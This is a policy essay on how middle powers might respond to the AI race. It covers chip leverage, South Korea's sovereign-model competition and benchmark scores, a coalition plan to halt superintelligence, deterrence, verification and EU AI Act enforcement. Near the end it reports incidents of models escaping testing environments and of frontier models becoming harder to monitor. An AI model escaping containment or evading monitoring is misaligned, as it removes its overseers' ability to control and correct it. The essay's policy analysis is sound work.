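Even a few years of leverage could be enough in the fast-moving Chokepoint World that Winter-Levy and colleagues describe, because the most important decisions about AI might come before any replacement for the controlled supplies was ready. Forethought also expects middle powers' leverage to shrink as the United States pulls ahead, so it advises them to press their demands early.

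That reply works better for some chokepoints than for others. Refusing to supply a lithography machine today reduces the number of chips a factory can make over the following years, so in a very fast race the refusal might come too late. Memory and finished processors go into data centres much sooner. If progress is as fast as the reply assumes, South Korea and Taiwan therefore have the most useful leverage, and both depend on the United States for their defence.

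## Building national or jointly owned models

A country with its own AI would depend less on US promises and would not have to threaten anyone to keep its services running. But governments use "sovereign AI" to mean at least four kinds of project, with costs ranging from the price of a few servers to hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Four projects under one name

The most ambitious project is to build a frontier model that matches the best American ones. Leicht estimates that a project of this kind would cost $500 billion over four years, but he told 80,000 Hours that the figure rests on educated guesses.

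A model for state use is far cheaper, because it only has to do a ministry's ordinary work well, such as summarising case files. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, estimate that Motif Technologies, a South Korean start-up with fewer than 30 employees, used about $15 million of compute to develop its Motif 3 model. The estimate includes experiments but not salaries. The South Korean programme that Motif took part in has a state budget of about $350 million. Its teams published their latest models in July 2026, less than a year after the government chose the first teams.

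National compute means data centres on a country's own territory. Fortune (2025) put the United Arab Emirates' spending on Stargate UAE, a data-centre project with OpenAI, at $20 billion. Leicht considers 18 to 24 months a realistic timeline for a large data centre, but public programmes can take longer. The EU announced its AI "gigafactories" in February 2025, and Brookings does not expect the first to start operating until about mid-2028.

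The quickest option is to adapt an open-weight model, because another developer has already paid for the training. The country then trains the model further on its own laws or language and runs it on its own machines. Upstage's technical page for a South Korean open-weight model, *Solar Open2 250B*, recommends running the model on eight Nvidia H200 chips. But licences can restrict such use. Kan and colleagues note that a company earning more than $20 million a year from hosting models needs a separate agreement to offer Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

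| Project | What the country still depends on | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | American chips and, at first, American coding tools | Losing access to the best models |
| Model for state use | Foreign chips | Foreign developers withdrawing their models or no longer publishing new ones |
| National compute | New chips, and therefore American export rules | Losing foreign cloud services |
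| Adapted open-weight model | Foreign developers for new versions | A supplier switching off its service |

The kind of project a government needs depends on how much it would lose if its model were six months behind. The Features and Targets newsletter essay *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that only competitive fields such as national security need the best model, because an opponent there can exploit even a small gap.

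### What national programmes have produced

South Korea offers the best test of a state programme. In June 2025 its science ministry launched a competition to build home-grown models that would reach 95% of the performance of the world's best models. It chose five teams that August, subsidised their chips, data and recruitment, and planned to eliminate one team about every six months.

The ministry dropped two teams in January 2026. One of them, Naver Cloud, had passed the benchmark tests but failed an independence test, according to the technology site Digital Today. Naver had used components from Alibaba's Qwen models to process images and sound. Kan and colleagues say the ministry settled its rule on such components only after the teams had submitted their models. Motif won the vacant place.

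By mid-August, the four remaining teams could be compared with foreign developers on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding into one score. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) gives the American scores and Motif's as of 13 August. Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026) gives the other Korean scores, and the blogger Simon Willison (2026) recorded the Chinese ones on 17 August.

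| Model | Country | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | United States | Closed | 63 |
| Fable 5 | United States | Closed | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 | United States | Closed | 61 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | Open weights | 53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Open weights | 53 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | China | Open weights | 52 |
| Motif 3 (Motif) | South Korea | Open weights | 47 |
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | South Korea | Open weights | 37 |
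| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | South Korea | Open weights | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | South Korea | Open weights | 31 |

Motif 3 reached 75% of the best score, short of the 95% target. All three Chinese models beat all four Korean ones. Qwen 3.8 27B has 27 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Solar Open 2, and any ministry could have downloaded it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Korean models, since the ministry's own tests also covered the Korean language, safety and reliability. Kan and colleagues call Motif 3, which was produced with $15 million of compute, the best open model from outside China. That makes it useful to buyers who will not use Chinese models.

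The ministry nevertheless eliminated Motif on 18 August. Benchmarks counted for 40% of the result, expert reviews for 35% and user tests for 25%. According to Kan and colleagues, Motif came first on benchmarks and last on the other two. They criticise the experts' vague criteria and point out that users knew whose model they were testing, which may have favoured famous companies. The ministry said the scores were close and that Motif's model was less usable.

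It also began to doubt the whole plan. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said the gap had widened since Anthropic released Mythos in April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. The ministry will still choose two finalists in February 2027, but it plans a separate frontier programme from March with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state money. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that most of the money would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and that participating companies would have to match the state's investment.

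Officials have described the new goal in different ways. According to Nam's report, it is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. President Lee Jae Myung promised parliament "world-leading performance", according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (2026). In August, the performance levels implied by those two goals were ten points apart on the index. The 2027 budget, which parliament passed on 2 December, includes 4.6 trillion won for AI chips, data and training specialists, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026).

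Scores for other countries' models come from different months, and Artificial Analysis has revised its scale, so they indicate only rough positions:

- **France:** Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 39.2 in a June 2026 copy of the index kept by MEO Advisors, which put it 39th. On a later version of the index, Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work but only 13.0 for science, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. Brookings notes Mistral's growing reliance on Nvidia's hardware, Microsoft's money and customers, and the sale of computing capacity.
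- **Canada:** Command A, an older model from Cohere, scored 13.5 in the June copy.
- **Switzerland:** Apertus, which Swiss public institutions released in September 2025, scored 7.7 in April 2026, according to CloudPrice's *Apertus 70B Instruct*. It does better on openness. AIAL, a research group in Dublin that studies AI accountability, gave the summary of its training data the highest marks of any it had assessed.
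- **United Arab Emirates:** Stargate UAE provides computing capacity, not a national model, and Fortune describes it as entirely reliant on American chips, software and infrastructure. Leicht says the Emirates had to struggle to get the chips at all and could not demand much else.

France and Canada have working AI companies whose models trail the most advanced ones. Switzerland has a model that researchers can inspect, which was one of its main purposes, but a hospital that wanted the most capable assistant would choose a different model.

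### Pooling money and markets

ECFR's proposed "capability club" is based on the possibility that today's methods will stop producing large gains. Its members would fund research into alternatives, such as AI that controls robots, in the hope of finding a cheaper way to develop frontier AI. They would also share computing capacity. The EU, for example, could open its gigafactories to Britain and Canada in return for money and the use of their machines. The club would offer its AI to poorer countries that now have to choose between American and Chinese systems.

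In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) gives timing as the objection to this approach, because basic research might produce results only after the Americans have deployed superintelligence. But if today's methods do stall, the club would have made a relatively cheap bet that nobody else had made.

Brookings recommends concentrating on regulated sectors such as hospitals, power grids, railways and ports rather than competing over general models. Buyers in these sectors often care more about who controls a system than about its price. A grid operator might refuse a cheap Chinese controller that a toy factory would accept.

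The proposal builds on Noetra, a Japanese company with investment from 44 companies and organisations, which is developing models for robots and other machines. Governments would commit part of their purchasing budgets in advance, and suppliers could borrow against those orders. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and construction work a year, so even 1% of that would exceed the €10 billion of public money on offer for the gigafactories.

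This plan has its own difficulties. Trade rules limit how far governments can favour certain suppliers. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Noetra's planned cluster needs about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and its robot model is not due until around 2030. Brookings expects a credible effort to cost several hundred billion dollars, compared with the tens of billions that existing European and national schemes could plausibly provide. The plan would be easier to divide into useful parts than a frontier model, but it might not be much cheaper.

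Leicht's frontier project would need about 3 million Blackwell-class chips, 300 times as many as South Korea plans to buy, though South Korea's would be newer. Governments would pay in all their money on the first day and could not withdraw it. A company organised like an American AI laboratory would spend it, largely on compute and on engineers hired from rivals. Each government would appoint one person to deal with the company, so that ministers could not interfere in its daily work.

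The most likely founders of a jointly owned model are the EU, Canada and Australia, because Britain, Japan and South Korea have more to lose from a quarrel with Washington. The project's engineers would work much more slowly without American coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software. Washington could block access to both these agents and the chips the project needs. Leicht suggests threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment in return, but this would expose the Netherlands to American retaliation.

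Leicht doesn't recommend starting such a project now. He would still rather let the United States build the models while its allies supply what it lacks, though he would change his mind if Washington blocked such arrangements. He expects each six months of delay to add at least $100 billion to the project's cost.

guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, proposes a cheaper first step. Middle powers would form a coalition to bargain with their combined chokepoints and use the same organisation to build a model only if the bargaining failed. Either plan would collapse if Washington won over the members one by one, but governments would discover this before they had spent $500 billion. The drawback is that a year of failed bargaining would make a frontier model harder to build.

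### Airbus and CERN

Advocates of joint projects often cite Airbus. According to the Hindustan Times, European countries could not individually compete with American aircraft makers, so they combined their companies and broke the American monopoly.

Unlike a committee, Airbus was one business with its own balance sheet and responsibility for delivering aircraft, and its first customers placed binding orders. Brookings contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European project for shared cloud and data infrastructure. Gaia-X had an association that wrote standards, but it had little capital and no product that anyone was responsible for. It never produced a competitor to the big American cloud companies.

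The Airbus analogy fails on timing because an airliner can sell for decades, while a frontier model can be out of date in months. Airbus needed more than 30 years to overtake Boeing in annual deliveries, and an AI coalition that took even five might have nothing worth selling. The first Airbus flew with American engines, which shows that a project can succeed while depending on a foreign supplier. But Washington had no strong security reason to withhold those engines, whereas it might well see a foreign frontier model as a danger.

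CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, lets governments share machines that none of them would buy alone. Its findings remain valuable whoever makes them first, so its members can wait years for a new collider. It also publishes its results and has no product to sell. A frontier AI developer would have to protect its model from theft, run it for millions of users and replace it constantly. CERN is therefore a better template for the joint research in ECFR's club than for Leicht's company.

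### Another racer or a smaller prize

One argument against national models is that each new developer adds a competitor to the race. In Gan's model, for example, a fourth or fifth company makes catastrophe more likely. The argument depends on the newcomer getting close enough to the frontier for the leaders to react, and on it wanting the same prize as they do. A public project might instead put safety first, but Stanford FSI finds that debates about AI sovereignty focus mainly on dependence on others and rarely cover large shared dangers such as rogue AI agents.

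The opposing argument is that widely available models shrink the winner's advantage. If everyone can download a model nearly as good as the best one, coming second is less of a disadvantage and there is less reason to hurry. This assumes that a lead of a few months is not decisive and that the leaders will slow down if the prize is smaller. Gan's result on open publication supports the argument only partly, because these projects mostly publish finished models, not research findings.

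Leicht gives reasons to expect the opposite response. If a good open model stayed four months behind the frontier, American officials would have four months to prepare defences before criminals had the same capabilities, and American companies would have four months to earn back their investment, so both might hurry. If superintelligence gave its owner an irreversible advantage within weeks, a free copy four months later would come too late to matter.

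Today's national models provide little support for either argument. Motif 3 was 16 points behind the best American model, and no leading developer is known to have changed its schedule because of a Korean, French or Swiss model. These models also add little to what users can already download, except for users who avoid Chinese models. Chinese models are a better test of whether availability slows the leaders. They were within ten points of the frontier in August, yet Brookings still expected very heavy investment by the biggest American companies. There is no sign that Chinese competition slowed those companies, though they might have spent even more without it.

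South Korea set out to protect itself, but the race has led it to try to catch up with the leading countries. Ryu justified the frontier programme partly by saying that those countries increasingly treat AI models as national security assets. The programme's planned state budget is ten times that of the original competition.

A $500 billion project, by contrast, would aim for parity with the United States and compete for scarce chips and researchers, and Leicht expects American retaliation. The argument that a national project adds another racer is therefore more convincing for a serious frontier attempt than for models built for state use, which would probably neither speed up nor slow the race much. A government that wants protection without adding a racer has good reason to choose the cheaper project.

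### Signs of a failing project

National projects seldom end with an announcement of failure. An auditor can look for earlier signs:

- **The goal changes whenever a foreign company releases a better model.** Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, describes how South Korea's government reconsidered its own plan before the final evaluation. Changing a bad plan is sensible, but a second change within a year would suggest that the programme has no stable purpose.
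- **A model that anyone can download does the work better.** Officials can test the national model against the best open-weight alternative on their own tasks every six months, without knowing which is which. If it keeps losing and there is no legal or security reason to prefer it, the money would be better spent on adapting the alternative.
- **Public money shrinks while the announcements continue.** The EU spoke in 2025 of €20 billion for gigafactories. Its July 2026 tender offers up to €10 billion of public money and relies on private investors for the rest.
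- **The best team leaves.** Kan and colleagues warn that Motif may have to move abroad to find capital and compute.
- **Foreign companies fill the national data centres.** South Korean companies plan 18.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2035, and Kan and colleagues expect much of it to go to OpenAI or Anthropic. This may be good business, but it protects South Korea only if contracts reserve enough capacity for domestic use in an emergency.
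- **The project has staff but no chips.** The 2027 budget proposal covered personnel for South Korea's original competition, while nearly all the money for chips was in the frontier programme. When the ministry presented the plan, it had not decided how to distribute them.

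## A coalition to halt or deter superintelligence

Middle powers could also agree among themselves to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. The fullest plan for this comes from Conjecture, an AI safety company, and ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Gabriel Alfour and Alex Amadori, who helped write it, do not assume that either superpower would cooperate at first.

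### The Vassal's Wager

The case for the plan rests on the same group's forecast, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), which assumes that AI will eventually do most AI research. From then on, whoever has the best AI would also improve it fastest, so the leader's advantage would grow until no other state could resist. In this forecast, the race ends with one superpower permanently dominating the world, humans losing control of AI, or a losing superpower starting a major war to stop the leader.

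The danger of war depends on how well the laggard can judge the leader's progress. If progress is easy to predict, or the leader fails to hide its own, the laggard will realise at some point that waiting means total defeat. Openness between rivals can build trust, but in this forecast it can also help the laggard decide when to attack.

A middle power would suffer from a war or a loss of control along with everyone else. Its remaining hope is to ally itself with a superpower that wins, a strategy the forecast calls the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a ruinous war on the way, and then respects the independence of an ally that can no longer resist. If each step had a 70% chance of going well once the earlier ones had, the wager would succeed only 24% of the time. Those probabilities are illustrative, but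 the middle power controls none of the four steps and has no remedy if the last one goes wrong.

The claim that the leader's advantage can only grow is open to doubt. A shortage of chips or slow experiments might hold the leader back even if AI did its research, and rivals might steal its methods. The future also becomes much harder to predict, according to the forecast itself, if AI stops improving before it can automate research. In that case, middle powers would still face mass manipulation, and they would lose diplomatic influence if foreign companies automated much of their economies. But a country that had chosen the wrong ally could probably survive the mistake and change course.

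An ally could bargain in advance for lasting terms, as Forethought advises, but it would have no sure way to enforce them.

### What members would forbid themselves

Members of the coalition would first give up the work they want to stop elsewhere. Alfour, Amadori and their colleagues suggest taking the details from six articles of a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses the draft, which is more than fifty pages long.

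The draft sets thresholds for the size of training runs. Governments would monitor large runs and prohibit the largest, including the kind that now produces frontier models. Better algorithms and chips will reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, so the draft also restricts research in sensitive areas. Members could keep narrower applications such as self-driving cars.

To check compliance, coalition members would track AI chips and verify what those chips compute. Research is harder to police because it can take place on a whiteboard. Under Article IX of a closely related draft treaty, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, each country would have a national agency to police research. The agency would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain what the treaty forbids and punish violations. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands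 of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so officials could interview many of them and rely on whistleblowers for the rest.

MIRI framed its draft as a deal between the United States and China that other countries would join later. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes another proposal that depends on those two countries, a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Under the middle-power plan, the middle powers would sign first, so the plan needs a way to put pressure on two superpowers that have not signed.

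### How the coalition would press outsiders

Members would first restrict trade with non-members by controlling exports of AI hardware and software and limiting imports of AI services. The suggested precedents are the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limit certain trade with countries outside them.

The penalties would increase as a country did more dangerous AI research outside the verification system. Members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut the country off from their economies. The agreement would specify in advance which research triggered which penalty, and all members would act at once. An outsider would know the limits, and if it retaliated, it would face the whole coalition instead of one exposed member.

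In extreme cases, members could use force. They would declare the most dangerous AI research an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves before the research produced a working system. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and states have long disputed how far this covers attacks that have not begun. Coalition members could agree on a broad reading, but other states would not have to accept it. The plan describes these measures as a departure from established custom and justifies them on the grounds that the winner of an AI race might take everything.

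None of this would begin until the signatories accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Countries could therefore sign without putting themselves at risk while the group was still too weak to matter.

The population requirement is the harder one to meet. The European Union has a little under a fifth of the world's output but only about one-twentieth of its people. India's shares are roughly the reverse, and together they would just pass both thresholds. Without India, a coalition of the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Brazil would have more than enough output but only about 12% of the world's population. It would need several more large countries, such as Indonesia, which already belongs to China's AI organisation.

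Several likely members have also made commitments to Washington. Japan, South Korea and the EU are among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, according to Brookings. The EU joined in late June 2026, despite France's initial opposition. Membership would not legally prevent the three from signing a prevention agreement, but the State Department has already objected to partners taking part in rival projects.

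Alfour, Amadori and their colleagues expect a coalition that passes the thresholds to attract others, because each new member makes exclusion more damaging. They hope that the rivalry between the superpowers would eventually help the coalition. If either China or the United States joined, it would add its weight to the sanctions on the other, so each would have a reason to join first. Joining is more plausible if a moratorium can be in a racing state's own interest, as it is in some cases in the model by Roussel and colleagues. However, a superpower might find it easier to persuade a few members to leave.

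### Why a member might leave

The agreement would hurt its members as soon as it took effect, because restrictions on AI services from non-members could deprive banks and hospitals in the coalition of their best tools. Members would be imposing on themselves something like the American cut-off of June 2026, with no end date.

Countries outside the coalition would benefit from any reduction in danger without making the sacrifices of membership, which gives each member a reason to leave those sacrifices to the others. Suppose that ten countries join, that a halt is worth 5 to each, and that each gives up 1 to be a member. If they succeed, each gains 4 overall. But if one country's departure lowers the chance of success by only ten percentage points, that country loses 0.5 in expected benefit by leaving and saves 1. All ten have the same incentive to leave, so the coalition falls apart.

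In the example, members would stay if leaving carried a penalty of more than 0.5, or if they believed a halt was worth more than 10. Amadori has proposed versions of both remedies in reply to an online critic. He suggests very heavy penalties for defectors, which the first version of the plan did not include, and argues that the coalition needs governments that are deeply convinced of the danger. A government would be hard to bribe if it expected even a successful American superintelligence to end its independence.

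That reply makes the plan depend on a change of mind that has not yet happened. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, credits the plan with honesty about how much action a halt would require, but thinks governments would never accept it, because it has "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection" and the countries involved are politically very different. A coalition would spread the burden, but someone would still have to convene it. Alfour wrote in an online discussion that any Western country could once have led the fight against large technology companies, but that he now found such leadership by a single country close to inconceivable.

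### If the superpowers retaliate

Imposing penalties together protects coalition members only if the superpower retaliates against all of them equally. The United States could instead offer one government chips and frontier models while threatening another with tariffs. The Netherlands would be especially vulnerable, because ASML cannot finish its most advanced machines without an American light source.

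Time may also be short. American or Chinese leaders who expected superintelligence within two to five years might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at permanent superiority. Amadori finds this objection reasonable and says the plan includes a right of self-defence because of it. He would be surprised if governments formed the coalition quickly enough to avoid imposing penalties. He thinks economic measures could slow the superpowers' AI programmes while middle powers prepared a military deterrent, and that the deterrent would have a good chance of working.

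The measures that would gain this time also become less effective with use. According to the forecast behind the plan, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes by withholding supplies, but the superpowers would build replacements at home within a few years. The Dutch experience with China suggests that replacing the most difficult machines may take longer. Even so, if a coalition imposed sanctions too early, they might no longer work by the time superintelligence was close, and if it waited, it might act too late.

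Leicht fears that the plan could do damage even if no government adopted it, because Americans would see it as a foreign attempt to regulate their economy without their votes and become more hostile to AI safety. Middle powers have little money and influence, and he thinks their governments would distrust advisers who asked them to use both on a global mission. He would rather help these countries defend themselves against the misuse of AI. He writes that using control of the chip supply chain to halt AI would be "economically suicidal", but that a few very bad years might convince some governments that they had no other choice.

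### Deterrence between the great powers

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the superpowers would deter one another from building superintelligence. As Delaney summarises their reasoning in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a great power that saw a rival about to build superintelligence would fear for its survival, so it would sabotage or attack the project before it succeeded. If every government expected this, none would gain by trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

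Deterrence relies on conditions that may not hold. Each side must be able to detect a dangerous project in time and stop it. It must also be willing to act, and the other side must believe that it is. An attack on a project must not grow into a general war. Hidden projects are harder to detect and stop, so *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that rivals may need early agreements against secrecy. For example, they could forbid data centres in bunkers or submarines and begin to record where all AI chips are.

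Leaders might also lose the nerve to enforce a halt. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises this worry but argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be frightened enough to enforce the same restraint on others. This argument is weaker for middle powers. A country with no frontier developer gives up little by promising not to build superintelligence, so its promise is weak evidence that it would risk a conflict to stop someone else from building it.

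Few middle powers could carry out such a threat alone against the United States or China, and for most it would mean threatening an ally. They could take part in less dangerous ways. A country with a large data-centre industry could refuse to host concealed facilities, chip-producing countries could share their sales records, and intelligence services could pass on warnings. Middle powers could also help define which capabilities are unacceptable, so that neither superpower had to guess what the other would tolerate.

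An independent coalition could also complicate an agreement between the United States and China. *The Closing Window* considers such an agreement plausible partly because each country could bring its allies along. If allies were less closely tied to either power, or if more countries could build advanced AI, a deal would need more parties. A coalition of middle powers would be easy to include if it had already accepted inspections, but not if it were sanctioning both superpowers.

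### Nuclear threats and the risk of war

Britain, France, India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, so in theory a middle power could threaten to use them against a country that was building superintelligence. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, by the group behind the prevention plan, gives reasons to doubt that this would work. It describes any nuclear red line as both "hazy and terminal". AI research advances by many small steps, and no single one is an obvious reason for nuclear war. A government that crossed the line a little could expect its opponent to hesitate, since carrying out the threat would probably destroy both countries.

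Sanctions avoid part of this problem because members can increase them gradually and withdraw them if a superpower complies. But if sanctions fail, the coalition again has only force, with the same uncertainty about when to use it. Amadori is confident in military deterrence, so he needs to explain why it would be more credible than the nuclear threats his group considers shaky. A conventional or digital attack on a few facilities would be a smaller step than a nuclear strike, but the United States and China could respond with far greater force than any coalition of middle powers has.

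The plan would also give more governments a reason to start a war that its supporters want to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against Racing to AGI*, think a preventive attack is most likely when the leader cannot convince others that it will never use its AI to dominate them. A formal right of self-defence would tempt a group of countries to attack, not just one rival superpower. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming first strike, even if unjustified, might make states quick to act in a crisis.

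Supporters can answer that the race already carries a risk of war, and that published limits are safer than secret ones. This is a fair point as long as both sides can tell whether someone has crossed a limit. A government that cared more about its independence than about extinction might also decide that its own nuclear arsenal was simpler and more reliable than a coalition. That choice would spread nuclear weapons without slowing AI.

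### Whether inspectors could recognise a forbidden project

Building superintelligence requires no unique machine or material that would reveal the attempt. The same data centre can train a model for scientific research and one that improves AI itself, and the people in charge may not know in advance how capable the result will be. *Article II* of the draft treaty therefore presumes that any AI development that exceeds the limits without the treaty agency's permission is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose.

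Inspectors would then have to measure a project's size instead of guessing its aim. However, the rule would also catch harmless large projects, and it might miss a team whose much more efficient algorithm kept it below the threshold. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* argues that monitoring is possible today because building superintelligence would take an industrial effort, but that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could change this within a few years. Restricting research is meant to delay that change. But research is harder to inspect than chips, and monitoring scientists closely could give an authoritarian government an excuse for surveillance.

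Non-members pose a bigger problem, because they would have no duty to admit inspectors. Unless the United States and China agreed to inspections voluntarily, the coalition would have to infer what they were doing from chip sales, satellite images, electricity use, informers and spying. Those sources might reveal a very large data centre, but usually not its purpose.

Applying MIRI's limits to both superpowers would also put them in violation from the start, because those limits cover the training runs that produce today's frontier models. The coalition would have to make them stop, which is usually harder than deterring them from starting. Their companies would have to publicly abandon products with millions of customers. A higher threshold for penalties would avoid an immediate confrontation, but the coalition would then need reliable tests to distinguish today's models from the dangerous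 ones.

Verification researchers have produced fairly detailed designs for inspecting countries that consent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* judges its design technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warns that changes in AI methods could make it less effective and that the political will does not exist. There is no public record of two rival governments testing such a system on each other's frontier data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves basic research questions open, including how to enforce rules against the spread of dangerous AI and whether early chip tracking would prevent secret projects. Inspections might also leak commercial or military secrets, so governments would want equipment that confirms compliance and reveals little else.

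### What governments have adopted

No government is known to have adopted any part of the middle-power agreement. The Dutch controls on chipmaking machines resemble the agreement's export measures, but they restrict one country and are unrelated to a general halt. Singapore, the EU and others made a much milder demand in September 2026, calling for common rules and testing.

The campaign has had more success with individual politicians. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that by May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians from several parties had signed a statement calling superintelligence a national and global security threat and asking for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The House of Lords held two debates on the subject in January. In March, a cross-party group in the House of Commons proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown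 of data centres or AI models in a catastrophic emergency. That power would apply only within Britain, where no company trains the leading models, so it would do more to protect the country than to restrain the race.

ControlAI competes with the AI industry for ministers' attention. The same analysis found that the industry had more than 530 documented meetings with British ministers about AI policy over the period it studied. In July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) described the politicians around Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, as still pressing for that recognition.

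In a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, former British defence secretary Browne (2026) argues that no state benefits from a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit it. His agreement would include the superpowers, as would the coalition that *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* describes.

In Canada, several members of parliament and senators, along with the Bloc Québécois's MPs as a group, support ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. The statement asks the Canadian government to negotiate an international ban with a "trust but verify" inspection system. It does not mention sanctions or force against countries that refuse.

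## Common rules, testing and declarations

No government has adopted the coalition plan, but dozens have written rules for AI in their own markets, set up institutes to test it or signed statements about it. A market rule binds every company that wants to sell in the territory. A public institute can usually test only what a company agrees to show it. A declaration creates no legal duty, though a company or government that ignores one it signed may damage its reputation.

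### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers foreign developers once they offer a general-purpose model in Europe. Since 2 August 2025 they have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also arrange testing by outside experts, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules.

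For a year the Commission could not punish a developer that ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with annual sales of €30 billion would risk a fine of up to €900 million, which is small beside the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised on the stock market in November. Losing its European customers would hurt a company more. But blocking a model would also take it away from European banks and hospitals, as the American order did in June, so the Commission has a reason to hesitate.

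Leicht doubts that the EU will enforce the Act against frontier developers at all. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his reasons, the EU has repeatedly delayed the law, enforcement is politically fragile, and the US government treats control of its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. The latest delays, however, affect a different part of the law. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring until December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts until August 2028. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

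### How the Commission has used them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the requests from the developers' side, since his firm represents some of the recipients. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other firms' models. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish trade site TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than thirty and describes two sets of questions, one on safety and the other on copyright and transparency.

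The summer's hacking incidents were the office's first hard case. In October, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying Euronews, reported that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Lawyers disagreed about whether the law applied, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The difficulty, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), is with models that escape from a testing environment. The Act mainly regulates models on the European market, and a model that breaks out of an American laboratory may not be on any market yet. If the lawyers who doubt that the Act applies are right, the strongest law outside the two leading countries doesn't cover the months when a developer uses a new model only internally.

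Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that all enforcement begins with requests for information and that an investigation could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Some October headlines had said the EU was already investigating the two companies. Every company had answered the first requests. On 6 November the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and what had happened in Europe. It also asked how the companies had corrected their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

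Virkkunen also said that both companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A duty to report cannot fix that, because a company can report only what it has noticed. The Commission has since asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

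By early December there was no public record of a fine, a restriction or a formal investigation of either company. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urge the EU first to evaluate the models if the answers are unsatisfactory, and ultimately to remove them from the market. The letter also points to a weakness in the rules, which is that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The EU therefore needs its own means of checking claims about compute and test results.

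### Whether the EU rules changed what companies do

The rules have made developers somewhat more answerable to a European regulator. The companies had to file incident reports and answer questions, and they did. Some of this disclosure would probably have happened anyway, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already published accounts of the summer's incidents. The answers to the Commission are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much more the companies disclosed because of the law.

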